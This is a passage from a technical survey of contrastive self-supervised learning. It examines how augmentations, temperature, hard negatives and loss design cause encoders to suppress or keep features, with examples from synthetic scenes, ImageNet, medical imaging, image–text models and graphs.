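By this standard, even with the re-rendered scenes, the encoder discarded factors that the views shared, although under the 2021 theorem everything shared should survive. When only the hues changed, both views showed the object at the same angle, but rotation scored 0.30, hardly more than can be predicted from the object's class alone. The spotlight's hue, which the table omits, scored 0.00 when only positions or only rotations changed, even though both views shared it.

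### Why the class vanished

The row for small crops shows most clearly how this can happen, because the output predicts the floor's hue perfectly and nothing else. The hue is a very good clue to which candidate is a view's partner. Knowing the class rules out about six candidates in seven, which gives at most $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits, whereas a hue measured to one part in a thousand gives almost 10 bits. An encoder that has learned the hue therefore gains little by also learning shapes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues likewise suspect that some of the content becomes redundant when the number of negatives is limited.

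This is feature suppression rather than loss by augmentation. The same small crops give a class accuracy of 1.00 when the colours are also distorted, so the crops had not removed the class information. Colour distortion helped because it made the easier clue unreliable.

Colour distortion alone leaves a different clue. It keeps every edge in place, so the network can match views by their layout. Position scores 0.61, which fits this explanation, while class drops to 0.42. Layout cannot fully explain the drop in class, though, because re-rendering the scene with new hues also keeps the edges in place and preserves class perfectly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute the difference to artificial regularities that editing pixels can introduce.

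Crops and colour distortion together spoil both clues. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that class is then the only content left, but their scores do not fully support this. With the popular combination of small crops and colour distortion, the representation keeps class but also much other information: rotation scores 0.56, twice what class alone allows, and the spotlight's position, which does not depend on class, scores 0.93.

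The result can also depend on one setting in the loss. Barlow Twins, a method that needs no negative pairs, makes the two views agree while keeping the coordinates of the output uncorrelated. With small crops, colour distortion and the default weight on decorrelation, its output predicted the floor's hue with an $R^2$ of 0.85 and the class with an accuracy of 0.81. With ten times that weight, the $R^2$ for hue fell to 0.16 and the accuracy for class rose to 0.99.

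The researchers repeated the test on MPI3D-real, a collection of more than a million real photographs of objects on a robotic arm. They also trained a supervised network on the augmented pictures to show what information the augmentations had left in them. The supervised network recovered the object's colour from small crops with an $R^2$ of 0.71, compared with 0.09 for the contrastive encoder. The contrastive encoder kept the camera height and background colour, both with an $R^2$ of 1.00. The crops therefore still showed the object's colour, but the contrastive encoder retained little of that information.

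For the object's size, however, the crops themselves destroyed information. The supervised score fell from 0.61 on the original photographs to 0.32 on small crops. The experiment is inconclusive about shape because the photographs were only 64 pixels wide and the supervised network scored just 0.25 on shape even without augmentation.

### What the standard recipe does to ordinary photographs

In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson and Gouk (2021) measured how far the representations of ordinary photographs move when the images are altered in known ways. They trained three ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method from 2020. The first used the default augmentations (crops, flips, colour distortion, greyscale and blur), the second used only the crops and flips, and the third used only the changes to colour and sharpness. For each of 1,000 photographs,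 they compared the representations of the original and an altered copy by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the alteration makes no difference.

After a change of hue, the similarity was 0.93 for the default encoder, 0.42 for the one trained on crops and flips, and 0.99 for the one trained on colour and blur. After a rotation, the figures were 0.45, 0.70 and 0.09, in the same order. Compared with the default, each specialised encoder was more stable under the kind of change it was trained on and less stable under the other kind. But the default encoder was far from invariant to blurring and cropping, with similarities of only 0.29 and 0.19, even though its training included both.

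Some of this carried over to real changes in viewpoint and lighting. The similarity between photographs of one object from different angles was 0.88 for the encoder trained on crops and flips and 0.64 for the one trained on colour and blur. The similarity between photographs of one material under lamps of different colour temperature was 0.78 for the crop-and-flip encoder and 0.99 for the colour-and-blur encoder. Unexpectedly, the crop-and-flip encoder was the most stable when a spotlight moved around an object, even though its training included no artificial changes of lighting.

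Ericsson and Gouk then trained linear models on the frozen representations for six tasks. The table gives accuracy for the three recognition tasks and $R^2$ for the three that require locating parts of a face or body.

| Task | Default recipe | Crops and flips only | Colour and blur only | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Caltech-101 objects | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
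| Flower species | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Facial landmarks (300W) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Facial landmarks (CelebA) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Body pose in sports | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

300W, a facial landmark task, gives the clearest case of augmentation removing information about real photographs. The task requires locating points such as the corner of an eye, and an encoder trained with crops and flips did this worse than a network with random weights. Training with colour changes alone gave a score of 0.68, and adding crops and flips, which makes the default recipe, lowered it to 0.47.

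The flower result has a different explanation. The encoder that scored 0.20 was trained without crops, and without them the network represents few photographs of the same species similarly. Ignoring petal colour does not account for the score, because the default recipe also distorts colour and does best of the three. For these flowers, at least, colour distortion helped more than it hurt.

Ericsson and Gouk conclude that different tasks need opposite invariances. The evidence is strong on 300W but weak elsewhere, because the default recipe trails by only 0.02 on CelebA and leads on body pose.

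Common augmentations do not teach some important invariances. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, measured how reliably single units in a network keep responding to an object category when something else in the image changes. A score of 100 means they always do. When other things hid part of the object, MoCo-v2 scored 84.2 and a supervised network scored 80.9. MoCo-v2 scored lower than the supervised network when the viewpoint changed (85.2 versus 89.5) and across different members of the same category (62.5 versus 66.1).

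The augmentations explain this pattern. A crop often removes part of a cow from view, much as an obstacle in front of it would. But cropping can't show the cow from the other side or replace it with a different cow. InfoNCE even treats images of two different cows as a negative pair and pushes their representations apart. Purushwalkam and Gupta instead took positive pairs from video by tracking a region from one frame to a later one. Among encoders trained on the same footage, the viewpoint score rose from 81.6 to 85.0 with this change.

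Whether crops preserve class information also depends on the photographs. ImageNet photographs usually show one object near the centre, so two crops tend to show parts of the same object. In a photograph of a living room, one crop may show a chair and the other a table, and alignment then makes the representations of chairs and tables more similar.

To test this, Purushwalkam and Gupta trained one encoder on 118,000 everyday scenes from the COCO collection, and another on the same number of single objects cut out of COCO. On test pictures of single objects, the scene-trained encoder had a mean average precision (a standard score for classifiers) of 71.9, against 75.3 for the object-trained one. On whole test scenes, the scene-trained encoder did better, with 64.4 against 59.6. Purushwalkam and Gupta suggest that it can benefit there from the background and from objects that usually appear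 together. If so, failing to tell a chair from a table can raise an encoder's score on an ordinary benchmark.

### Before and after the projection head

Ericsson and Gouk also ran their ImageNet encoders on the Causal3DIdent scenes. The encoder trained with colour and blur augmentations predicted floor hue with an $R^2$ of 0.88 and object hue with 0.56. The small encoder that von Kügelgen and colleagues trained with colour distortion had scored 0.01 and 0.10. The two experiments used networks of different sizes and different training images. Ericsson and Gouk also evaluated the representation $h$, while the low scores come from the output used to compute the loss.

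In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) measured the difference between $h$ and $z$ by training a linear probe at each layer of a ResNet-50 with a three-layer head. For self-supervised methods, accuracy on ImageNet was up to about 30 percentage points higher before the head than after it. At least for classifying ImageNet objects, most of the information that seems discarded at the output is still available when the head is removed.

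Bordes and colleagues rendered objects on a coloured floor under a spotlight and tried to predict each factor of the scene from each layer of a SimCLR network. Every factor was easiest to predict from a layer before the head, but the best layer varied. The object's rotation was easiest to predict from the last block of the encoder, and the spotlight's hue from the block before it. Always taking $h$ from the end of the encoder may therefore lose information that was available in an earlier layer.

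Networks trained with labels also lose factors towards the output. Bordes and colleagues trained another network with labels to predict the object's rotation. Rotation was most accessible in the last layer, but the spotlight's position was most accessible three to five layers earlier. A network discards information that its training objective does not require, whether that objective comes from labels or from augmentations. This fits their finding that removing the head matters less when the positive pairs suit the downstream task.

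Von Kügelgen and colleagues also probed a 100-dimensional layer before the projection head. After training with colour distortion alone, class accuracy was 0.71 at this layer and 0.42 at the output. With small crops, it was 0.20 and 0.14. Using the earlier layer therefore did not make up for a bad choice of augmentation, since most of the class information was still missing after small crops.

They argue that such a layer is useful because it holds more of the content than the output does and little more of the style. The claim about style holds for hue under colour distortion, where the object's hue scored 0.13 before the head and 0.10 after it, but not for position. When the researchers changed positions and rendered the scenes again, the object's horizontal position scored 0.78 before the head and 0.01 after it, although position was style by construction. After small crops with colour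 distortion, the hue of the floor scored 0.58 before the head and 0.02 after it. How much of an altered factor survives in $h$ therefore varies widely with the factor and the recipe, so one has to measure it.

### Stronger augmentation in medical images

Augmentation recipes tuned on ImageNet may work poorly on medical scans. Wei and Yuan (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Invariance in Contrastive Learning*, argue that diagnosis often depends on subtle features, which intensity changes can obscure and geometric changes can distort. An encoder trained to give both views of a scan the same representation may therefore learn to ignore signs of disease. They call this "spurious invariance", by which they mean that augmentation leads the encoder to discard useful features, not that it keeps spurious ones.

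Wei and Yuan tested the idea on three-dimensional CT scans with three strengths of augmentation. The mildest rotated the scans and masked out regions. The middle one added random noise and random changes to contrast and brightness, each with probability 0.4, and the strongest also stretched, sheared and shifted the scans half of the time. After pre-training, they fine-tuned the network to outline 13 abdominal structures and scored it by Dice, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines and is 100 for a perfect match.

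The standard contrastive baseline scored 81.07 with the mildest augmentation, 80.75 with the middle strength and 80.65 with the strongest. Wei and Yuan's method represents each view as a probability distribution and relaxes alignment where views are unreliable. It scored 83.02, 83.20 and 83.27 at the same three strengths.

The baseline declined, as they predicted, but only by 0.42 points on six validation scans, and the comparison has no error bars. The decline looks larger relative to the benefit of pre-training. A network of the same design scored 80.53 when trained from scratch, so pre-training added 0.54 points with mild augmentation and 0.12 with strong. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder's weights, so these scores do not directly measure what the pre-trained representation had lost.

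A smaller experiment by Idris, Mohammed and Fanijo (2025), reported in *Stronger is not better*, found a wider gap. They pre-trained with SimCLR on images of polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall, and then fine-tuned a network to outline the polyps. They compared SimCLR's usual crops, colour distortion and blur with a basic recipe of resizing, rotation and flips. They scored the results by dividing the area that the predicted and true outlines share by the total area that the two cover.

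With batches of 8 images, the usual recipe scored 0.693 and the basic one 0.726, a gap of 0.033. The gap narrowed to 0.026 with batches of 16 and 0.019 with batches of 32. With batches of 64 and starting weights pretrained on ImageNet, it almost disappeared (0.819 against 0.820). These results all come from one dataset of 1,000 images. The recipes also differ in both the type and strength of their augmentations, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap comes from colour distortion hurting performance and how much from rotation improving it.

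Medical images may be especially vulnerable to strong augmentation because they look so much alike, an explanation that *Enhancing Contrastive Learning for Retinal Imaging via Adjusted Augmentation Scales* (2025) proposes for retinal photographs. Pictures of different animals usually still look different after heavy distortion, but two retinas may differ only in a few small vessels or spots, so strong augmentation can make views of different eyes overlap. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, stronger augmentation stops helping at that point.

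The retinal experiments used DINO, a method in which one network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. They compared encoders trained with strong and weak augmentations. Even adding augmentations designed for medical images to the weak recipe lowered performance. It also moved views of the same image further apart in the representation and views of different images closer together.

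## Can the loss drop a causal feature that both views share?

A contrastive encoder can lose a feature that its augmentations leave intact. Small crops of the Causal3DIdent scenes still showed enough of each object to identify it, but the encoder kept the floor's hue and lost the object's class. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that InfoNCE can reach its minimum whether or not the encoder keeps a given feature. This result is compatible with the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, under which every minimiser keeps all the content, because the two results assume different sizes for the encoder's output.

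### When is a feature suppressed?

Robinson and colleagues assume that each input arises from several independent features $z^1, \ldots, z^n$, and that the encoder $f$ maps it to a point on the unit sphere. The encoder suppresses feature $j$ if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes:

$$p\big(f(x) \mid z^j = a\big) = p\big(f(x) \mid z^j = b\big) \quad \text{for all } a, b$$

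An encoder distinguishes a feature if different values of the feature always produce non-overlapping sets of outputs. If it distinguishes coat colour, for example, the output determines the colour. If it suppresses coat colour, no classifier, however complex, can predict the colour from the output better than chance. Most real encoders fall between these two cases.

This definition suits features that vary independently, but cows and meadows are correlated. In the two-bit example, a code that records only colour still predicts shape 90% of the time. Under this definition, it therefore does not suppress shape, even though it fails to predict shape once the two are no longer correlated.

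Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, use a looser definition. They count a feature as suppressed if no linear function of the representation predicts it exactly. That includes features that the representation encodes only nonlinearly, which the linear probes in most of these experiments may also miss.

### Why the lowest loss permits suppression

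Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, and the direction a cow faces is also an angle. Suppose the two angles are independent and evenly distributed, both views of a photograph always share them, and the encoder outputs a point on a circle. One encoder could output only the hue, and another only the direction. Each gives both views the same output, so alignment is perfect, and each spreads its outputs evenly around the circle, so uniformity is perfect. With unlimited negatives, no encoder can have a lower loss, even though each of these two discards an angle that both views share.

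Robinson and colleagues generalise this argument in their Proposition 1. They assume that every feature is evenly distributed on a sphere of the same dimension as the output. For any feature, the loss then has one minimiser that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it. An encoder can therefore suppress a feature even when training has fully minimised the loss.

The content in this example has two dimensions, but the output has only one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give the output exactly as many dimensions as the content. If the encoder could output two numbers, its outputs would lie on a curve within a square if it recorded only the hue, but would fill the square if it recorded both angles. The entropy term favours filling the square, and the theorem then rules out both one-feature encoders.

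Von Kügelgen and colleagues also require the encoder to be smooth, while Proposition 1 allows almost any function. For example, an encoder could write the two angles as decimals and interleave their digits, packing both into a single evenly spread number. That encoder would also minimise the loss on the circle, but its output would jump at tiny changes of hue, and training is unlikely to find it.

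*Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (Gui, Ma and Ma, 2025) supports the explanation that shared features are dropped when the representation lacks room for them. The paper analyses InfoNCE with a temperature learned during training, as in many image–text models. If some pair of encoders can align perfectly while capturing everything the two views share, then every minimiser of the loss captures all of it and uses only as many dimensions as it needs. In simulations with five shared variables, accuracy at matching paired views levelled off once the output had more than five dimensions.

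The number of output dimensions cannot fully explain whether the loss drops a shared feature, though. Both Proposition 1 and the theorem of Gui and colleagues assume unlimited negatives. With an ordinary batch, an encoder can have plenty of spare dimensions, but using them may barely lower the loss.

### How a few bits can crowd out a photograph

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, measured how much easily learned information it takes to suppress the other features. They gave each image a random whole number and added its binary digits (bits) as extra channels alongside red, green and blue. The augmentations changed the colours and crops but not the bits, so both views carried the same number.

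A batch of 256 images gives each view 510 negatives. A 5-bit number has 32 possible values, so about 16 of the negatives share the partner's value, and the encoder must use the picture to tell the partner from these negatives. A 15-bit number has 32,768 possible values, so in about 99% of cases no negative shares the partner's value. The number alone then identifies the partner, much as the floor's hue did in the Causal3DIdent scenes.

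On CIFAR-10, adding fewer than 15 bits was enough to make the encoder ignore the images completely. Changing the batch size, the form of the contrastive loss or the temperature did not prevent this. Larger batches help only a little, because each additional shared bit requires a batch twice as large. Chen, Luo and Li estimate that 30 bits would require more than a billion images per batch. The added bits did much less damage to a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input instead of matching views.

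Real cameras don't produce channels like these, but the researchers found the same effect with visible objects. They placed two handwritten digits on a canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. They kept one digit 20 pixels wide and increased the width of the other from 20 to 80 pixels. After training, they tested how well a linear probe could recognise the small digit on its own. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent.

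| Width of the other digit | 20 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 74.5 | 39.9 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| Untrained network | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |

The supervised network saw the same crops and scored 99.0% on the small digit even beside the largest one, so neither cropping nor overlap had hidden it. SimCLR's failure on the small digit is therefore a clear case of feature suppression. SimCLR recognised the larger digit with at least 97% accuracy throughout. A lower temperature delayed the suppression but did not prevent it.

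A third dataset consisted of ImageNet photographs overlaid with copies of a handwritten digit. As the number of different digits in the training set rose, the probe got better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising the objects behind them. A supervised network trained to recognise the objects was hardly affected.

### Lower loss with worse shape

If easy features can satisfy the loss, an encoder with a lower loss might be worse at the task someone cares about. Robinson and colleagues tested this on two datasets. Trifeature contains 100,000 images that cover every combination of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. STL-digits places nine copies of a handwritten digit on a photograph of an object. They trained 33 SimCLR encoders on Trifeature and 7 on STL-digits, with different settings, and compared each encoder's loss with the errors of linear probes. On Trifeature they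 left out the colour distortion and greyscale augmentations so that both views shared the colour.

Encoders with a lower loss were better at predicting colour and digits but worse at predicting shape, texture and the objects in the photographs.

These correlations may partly reflect the choice of temperature. The encoders differed in temperature or in how difficult their negatives were, but Robinson and colleagues calculated every loss at a temperature of 0.5. Encoders trained at a lower temperature had therefore been minimising a different loss from the one used in the comparison. The correlations also do not establish that the encoding of shape gets worse as the loss falls within a single run. A separate result on STL-digits comes closer to showing this. With the easiest settings, a probe recognised objects less accurately after training than it had when the network's weights were random.

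*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reports a similar pattern on Trifeature, where encoders trained with SimCLR and with MoCo-v2 both represented colour and texture well but shape poorly.

### Trading one feature for another

The temperature $\tau$ affects which features the encoder learns because it controls how much each negative matters. The loss pushes each negative away with a force proportional to $\exp(\mathrm{sim}/\tau)$. If two negatives have similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the current view, the more similar one gets about 5 times the force at a temperature of 0.5 and about 3,000 times at 0.1.

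Suppose the encoder has so far learned only colour. The most similar negatives are the ones with the same colour, and a low temperature concentrates training on them. Colour cannot separate them from the partner, so the loss can fall further only if the encoder learns texture or shape. Hard negative sampling has much the same effect by drawing similar negatives more often, to a degree set by a parameter $\beta$.

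On Trifeature, a high temperature or a small $\beta$ gave good predictions of colour but poor predictions of shape and texture. A low temperature or a large $\beta$ reversed this. On STL-digits, harder negatives improved object recognition but worsened digit recognition.

Proposition 2 explains why the gain has a drawback. Suppose that a view, its partner and all its negatives have the same value of some feature, such as shape, although that value can differ between comparisons. To minimise the loss, the encoder has to spread the images of each shape evenly over the whole sphere. The outputs for triangles then have the same distribution as the outputs for squares, which is the definition of suppressing shape. In practice, hard negatives share many but not all features with the partner, so the pressure to suppress them is weaker than in the proposition.

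Whether this helps with the cow on the beach depends on what the negatives share with the image they are compared to. If a cow in a meadow is compared only with other animals in meadows, the grass doesn't help identify the matching view, so the encoder may learn to drop it. For the same reason, comparing the cow only with other cows may teach the encoder to drop the features that make it a cow. Hard negative sampling selects negatives by similarity in the current representation, which doesn't indicate whether the shared feature is causal or spurious.

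### Implicit feature modification

To avoid this trade, Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification, which makes the comparison harder without fixing any feature in advance. It moves the partner's output and each negative's output by at most $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss most.

Write $v$ for the output of the current view, $v^+$ for its partner's and $v_i^-$ for those of the negatives, all of length 1. Let $p^+$ and $p_i$ be the probabilities that the model assigns to the partner and to negative $i$. Differentiating InfoNCE gives

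$$\nabla_{v_i^-}\ell = \frac{p_i}{\tau}\,v, \qquad \nabla_{v^+}\ell = -\frac{1-p^+}{\tau}\,v$$

Both gradients lie along $v$, wherever the other outputs are. The adversary's best move is therefore to shift every negative to $v_i^- + \varepsilon v$ and the partner to $v^+ - \varepsilon v$. Since $v$ has length 1, this raises every negative similarity $s_i = v^\top v_i^-$ by $\varepsilon$ and lowers the positive similarity $s^+ = v^\top v^+$ by $\varepsilon$. In terms of the original similarities, the loss becomes

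$$\ell_\varepsilon = \log\Big(1 + e^{2\varepsilon/\tau} \sum_i e^{(s_i - s^+)/\tau}\Big)$$

Training minimises the average of the ordinary loss and this one, so that the encoder is trained both to keep the features it already uses and to learn others. The change takes two lines of code and adds no noticeable computation.

For example, suppose the partner has similarity 0.9, two negatives have similarity 0.1, and the temperature is 0.1. The ordinary loss is about 0.0007. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the similarities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the loss rises about sevenfold, to 0.005. An encoder that already separates the partner from these negatives can therefore still lower its loss by learning further features.

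The formula also suggests that $\ell_\varepsilon$ should achieve little against a shortcut of 15 bits. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the ordinary loss, so $\ell_\varepsilon$ is InfoNCE with each negative counted $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times. In the example that is about 7.4 times, equivalent to fewer than three extra bits. At a temperature of 0.5 it is only 1.5 times.

The experiments show consistent but mostly small gains. On Trifeature, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the method improved the prediction of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. On STL-digits it improved object recognition slightly without harming digit recognition. With MoCo-v2 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% at the best setting, and on CIFAR-100 from 69.0% to 70.3%.

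The largest gain came from CT scans of 9,180 people in a study of chronic lung disease. A linear model that predicted how much air a person could breathe out in one second had an $R^2$ of 0.566 with the standard representation and 0.615 with the modified one. With the same setting, the accuracy of predicting breathlessness on a five-grade scale stayed at 50.4%.

Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly show which features the adversary has removed. They also consider the method unsuitable for removing pixel-level shortcuts, because it acts on outputs rather than pixels.

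Wu and colleagues change the loss instead. They treat each photograph as a class with two members, its two views, and maximise $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W^{-1}\Sigma_B)$, where $\Sigma_B$ measures how much the outputs vary between photographs and $\Sigma_W$ how much they vary between views of one photograph. Their method did better than the self-supervised baselines at diagnosing a rare leukaemia from images of blood cells, but the held-out test had only 24 patients.

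### Why training favours the easier feature

Proposition 1 shows that minimisers with and without a feature both exist, but it doesn't determine which one training will find. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) argue that the outcome results from simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to settle on simple solutions.

The analysis uses a linear encoder, $f(x) = Wx + b$, trained with a close relative of InfoNCE. Each input is the sum of a class feature, a subclass feature, one of many irrelevant features, and noise. In the cow example, the class might be cow or camel, and an irrelevant feature might be grass or sand. Each feature has a variance, which measures how well it distinguishes inputs across the whole dataset.

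Suppose the output has too few dimensions for all the features, and the class feature's variance is not among the largest. Xue and colleagues prove that some encoder with the lowest possible loss still represents the class. But the minimiser with the smallest weights, which is the simplest by their definition, gives the class feature a weight of exactly zero. It uses its limited dimensions for the features that best distinguish the inputs.

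Gradient descent behaved this way in their simulations. As they increased the variance of one irrelevant feature, the encoder dropped the class feature at about the point where the irrelevant feature's variance became larger. They note that it is still unknown whether gradient descent always finds the solution with the smallest weights for losses of this kind. The proof also does not cover deep networks.

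If lack of room is the problem, a larger output should help. Xue and colleagues added one random bit to CIFAR-100 images and trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths. Accuracy on the 100 classes rose from 11.7% at width 4 to 34.1% at width 64 and 38.5% at width 128. But wider networks are also more capable in general, so the larger output may account for only part of this gain.

Enlarging the output does not always preserve the class feature. In a second theorem, the augmentations slightly disturb the class feature but leave the irrelevant features unchanged, and there are so many irrelevant features that nearly every image has its own. The minimiser with the smallest weights then drops the class feature, however large the output is. This fits the experiment with 15 random bits, where digit recognition failed even with larger outputs. The remedy requires first identifying the irrelevant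 feature, then using an augmentation that disrupts it.

Labels can supply that knowledge. On handwritten digits with random bits, adding a supervised contrastive term, which pulls together images of the same class, raised accuracy from 61.2% to 79.4%.

### When the second view is a text

Image–text models such as CLIP pair each photograph with its caption. Engineers have less control over which easy features these two views share than they have with crops, whose strength they can set.

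In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) added such a feature by giving each photograph its own number, printed on the picture as handwritten digits and appended to the captions. They then trained a small model called VSE++ from scratch and fine-tuned CLIP. Both models matched images and captions perfectly when the test data included the numbers. Without them, VSE++ scored zero, and CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning. Adding numbers to only the pictures or only the captions did little or no harm, so the damage came from the numbers being shared. The models suppressed the rest of the shared content because the numbers were enough to match each picture to its captions. Implicit feature modification only partly reduced the damage, as expected when a number identifies every photograph.

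Ordinary captions contain shortcuts too. Long captions usually open with a one-sentence summary, and Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) found in *CLIP Is Shortsighted* that models rely heavily on it. They tested Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on long captions, on finding the photograph that a caption describes. Swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered its score by 9.7%, and deleting the first lowered it by 17.1%. Deletion removes information, so the swap is the better evidence. Training on captions without the summary, with the other sentences sampled at random, made the model less sensitive to sentence order and better at retrieval.

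Adding detail to the data may not help if using that detail doesn't lower the loss. *SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP models got worse when richer, machine-written captions replaced all the original ones. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) found that, in models that match sounds with text, adding data that explicitly described a suppressed attribute did not restore it, but changing the structure of the training collection did.

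The most detailed case comes from radiology, where the features that could be lost matter for diagnosis. Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, trained a CLIP-style model on chest X-rays and their reports. With batches of 128, its ability to recognise findings from short text prompts improved and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. A supervised classifier built on the same network did not decline in this way, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation.

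Their explanation is that many patients have the same findings. A report of "no pleural effusion" is true of many X-rays in the batch, but the loss counts it as correct for only one. Suppose $m$ reports in the batch are true of a given X-ray. An encoder that represents only clinical findings must score them all equally, so it can give the X-ray's own report a probability of at most $1/m$, and its loss cannot fall below $\log m$, which is about 2.77 for 16 reports. To get a lower loss, the encoder has to identify that report by something other than the findings, such as the report's wording or a marker on the film. Proposition 2 describes the extreme case, in which every negative shares the findings.

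Gao and colleagues checked the explanation in two ways. They built a synthetic dataset of simple objects whose descriptions overlap the way radiology reports do. Performance on it peaked near the floor they had calculated in advance. On the X-rays, they tested whether the model located an enlarged heart in the right part of the image. It did so in 39.4% of cases at its peak and in 21.3% at the end of training, when it responded more to markers and medical devices.

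Larger batches made things worse. When training begins, the ratio between the push towards singling out the partner and the push towards the findings, measured by squared length, is

$$\Gamma = \frac{B(m-1)}{B-m}$$

where $B$ is the batch size. If one report in eight is true of the X-ray, the push towards the findings makes up about 5.5% of the total for a batch of 128 and 0.7% for a batch of 1,024. At the larger size, the model learned almost nothing.

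The remedy, CorLIP, counts every report whose statements agree with the X-ray as a positive. It largely removed the decline and kept training stable with batches of up to 2,048. But it relies on software that extracts findings from the reports, and someone has to choose how fine the software's categories are. If it puts effusions in the left and right lung in one category, the loss will treat them as equivalent and push the encoder toward discarding which side the effusion is on.

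## Does graph contrastive learning discard causal information?

In *Spectral Augmentation for Self-Supervised Learning on Graphs*, Lin, Chen and Wang (2022) argue that good augmentations are less obvious for graphs than for images, partly because their effects are harder to check. It is much harder to tell whether a citation network still holds what matters after a program has deleted a fifth of its links than to see that a cropped photograph still shows a cow. In *Graph Contrastive Invariant Learning from the Causal Perspective*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024) go further, arguing that the usual graph augmentations mix causal and non-causal information. They propose a method called GCIL to separate the two.

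### Node classification and random edge dropping

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them. In Cora, a standard test set, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are citations. Each paper has 1,433 features that describe its text. The task, called node classification, is to assign each paper to one of seven topics when the topics of only a few papers are known.

The encoder is usually a graph convolutional network (GCN). Each layer averages a node's features with those of its neighbours and then applies a learned transformation, so a two-layer network combines information from nodes up to two links away.

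The commonest way to make a view is to delete edges at random. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, in which $A_{ij}$ is 1 if papers $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. Jian, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Spectral Augmentation for Contrast-based Graph Self-Supervised Learning*, write the altered graph as

$$A' = A \odot M$$

where $M$ is a random matrix of ones and zeros and $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The same paper in two altered graphs forms a positive pair, and the other papers supply the negatives.

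Suppose a genetics paper has four links, and each view drops half of all links. A given link survives in both views with probability 1/4, so on average the views share only one of the four. If all four neighbours are genetics papers, even one is a good clue to the topic. But the number of links changes from view to view, so alignment discourages the encoder from recording it. That does no harm when naming the topic, but it could matter when predicting which papers are influential.

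Augmentation damages molecules more easily. If each view drops 20% of the bonds, a ring of six bonds stays intact in only $0.8^6 \approx 26\%$ of views. *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift* (Zeng and Gan, 2025) warns that ordinary graph augmentation can destroy stable features in this way, such as a functional group, the part of a molecule that determines the property of interest.

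### What the causal argument establishes

Mo and colleagues start from an SCM in which causal variables $C$ and non-causal variables $S$ together produce the graph, and only $C$ influences the label. Let $C_A$ and $S_A$ be the values in one view, and $C_B$ and $S_B$ the values in the other. They argue that contrast isolates the causal variables only if

$$C_A = C_B = C \quad \text{and} \quad S_A \neq S_B$$

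Random edge dropping takes no account of which edges carry $C$ and which carry $S$, so it cannot ensure either condition.

Violating each condition has a different effect. If the views differ in $C$, alignment may remove part of $C$ (loss by augmentation), whereas if they agree in $S$, the encoder may keep $S$ (spurious retention). Mo and colleagues develop only the second case. They infer that the representation will contain both $C$ and $S$, so a classifier's prediction $h(C, S)$ can change when $S$ changes, even if $C$ does not. Yet they conclude that "previous methods may discard the causal information contained in the original graph".

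That conclusion may be true, since dropping bonds can break a functional group, but their derivation doesn't establish it. Their experiments measure only classification performance and the correlations between dimensions. Neither measurement shows whether an ordinary encoder has lost a causal factor or kept too many other factors.

Even the argument for spurious retention fits poorly with their own assumptions. They assume that $S$ carries no information about the downstream task and has no causal relation to $C$. $S$ is then unrelated to the label even in the training data, so it is not a spurious factor like the grass in the cow photographs. Given enough labelled papers, a classifier would learn to ignore it. With only 20 labelled papers per topic, the classifier might fit a chance pattern in $S$, but that is ordinary overfitting. The danger under distribution shift arises only if $S$ and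 the label are correlated, which their assumptions rule out.

### Frequencies on a graph

To fix the problem, Mo and colleagues need to change $S$ and leave $C$ alone without knowing what either is. They use graph frequency, which measures how much a pattern changes along the edges of a graph.

Suppose that six papers form a ring, each linked to the next, and give each paper $i$ a number $f_i$. If $d_i$ is the number of links that paper $i$ has, the frequency of the pattern is

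$$\frac{\sum_{\text{edges } (i,j)} (f_i - f_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i f_i^2}$$

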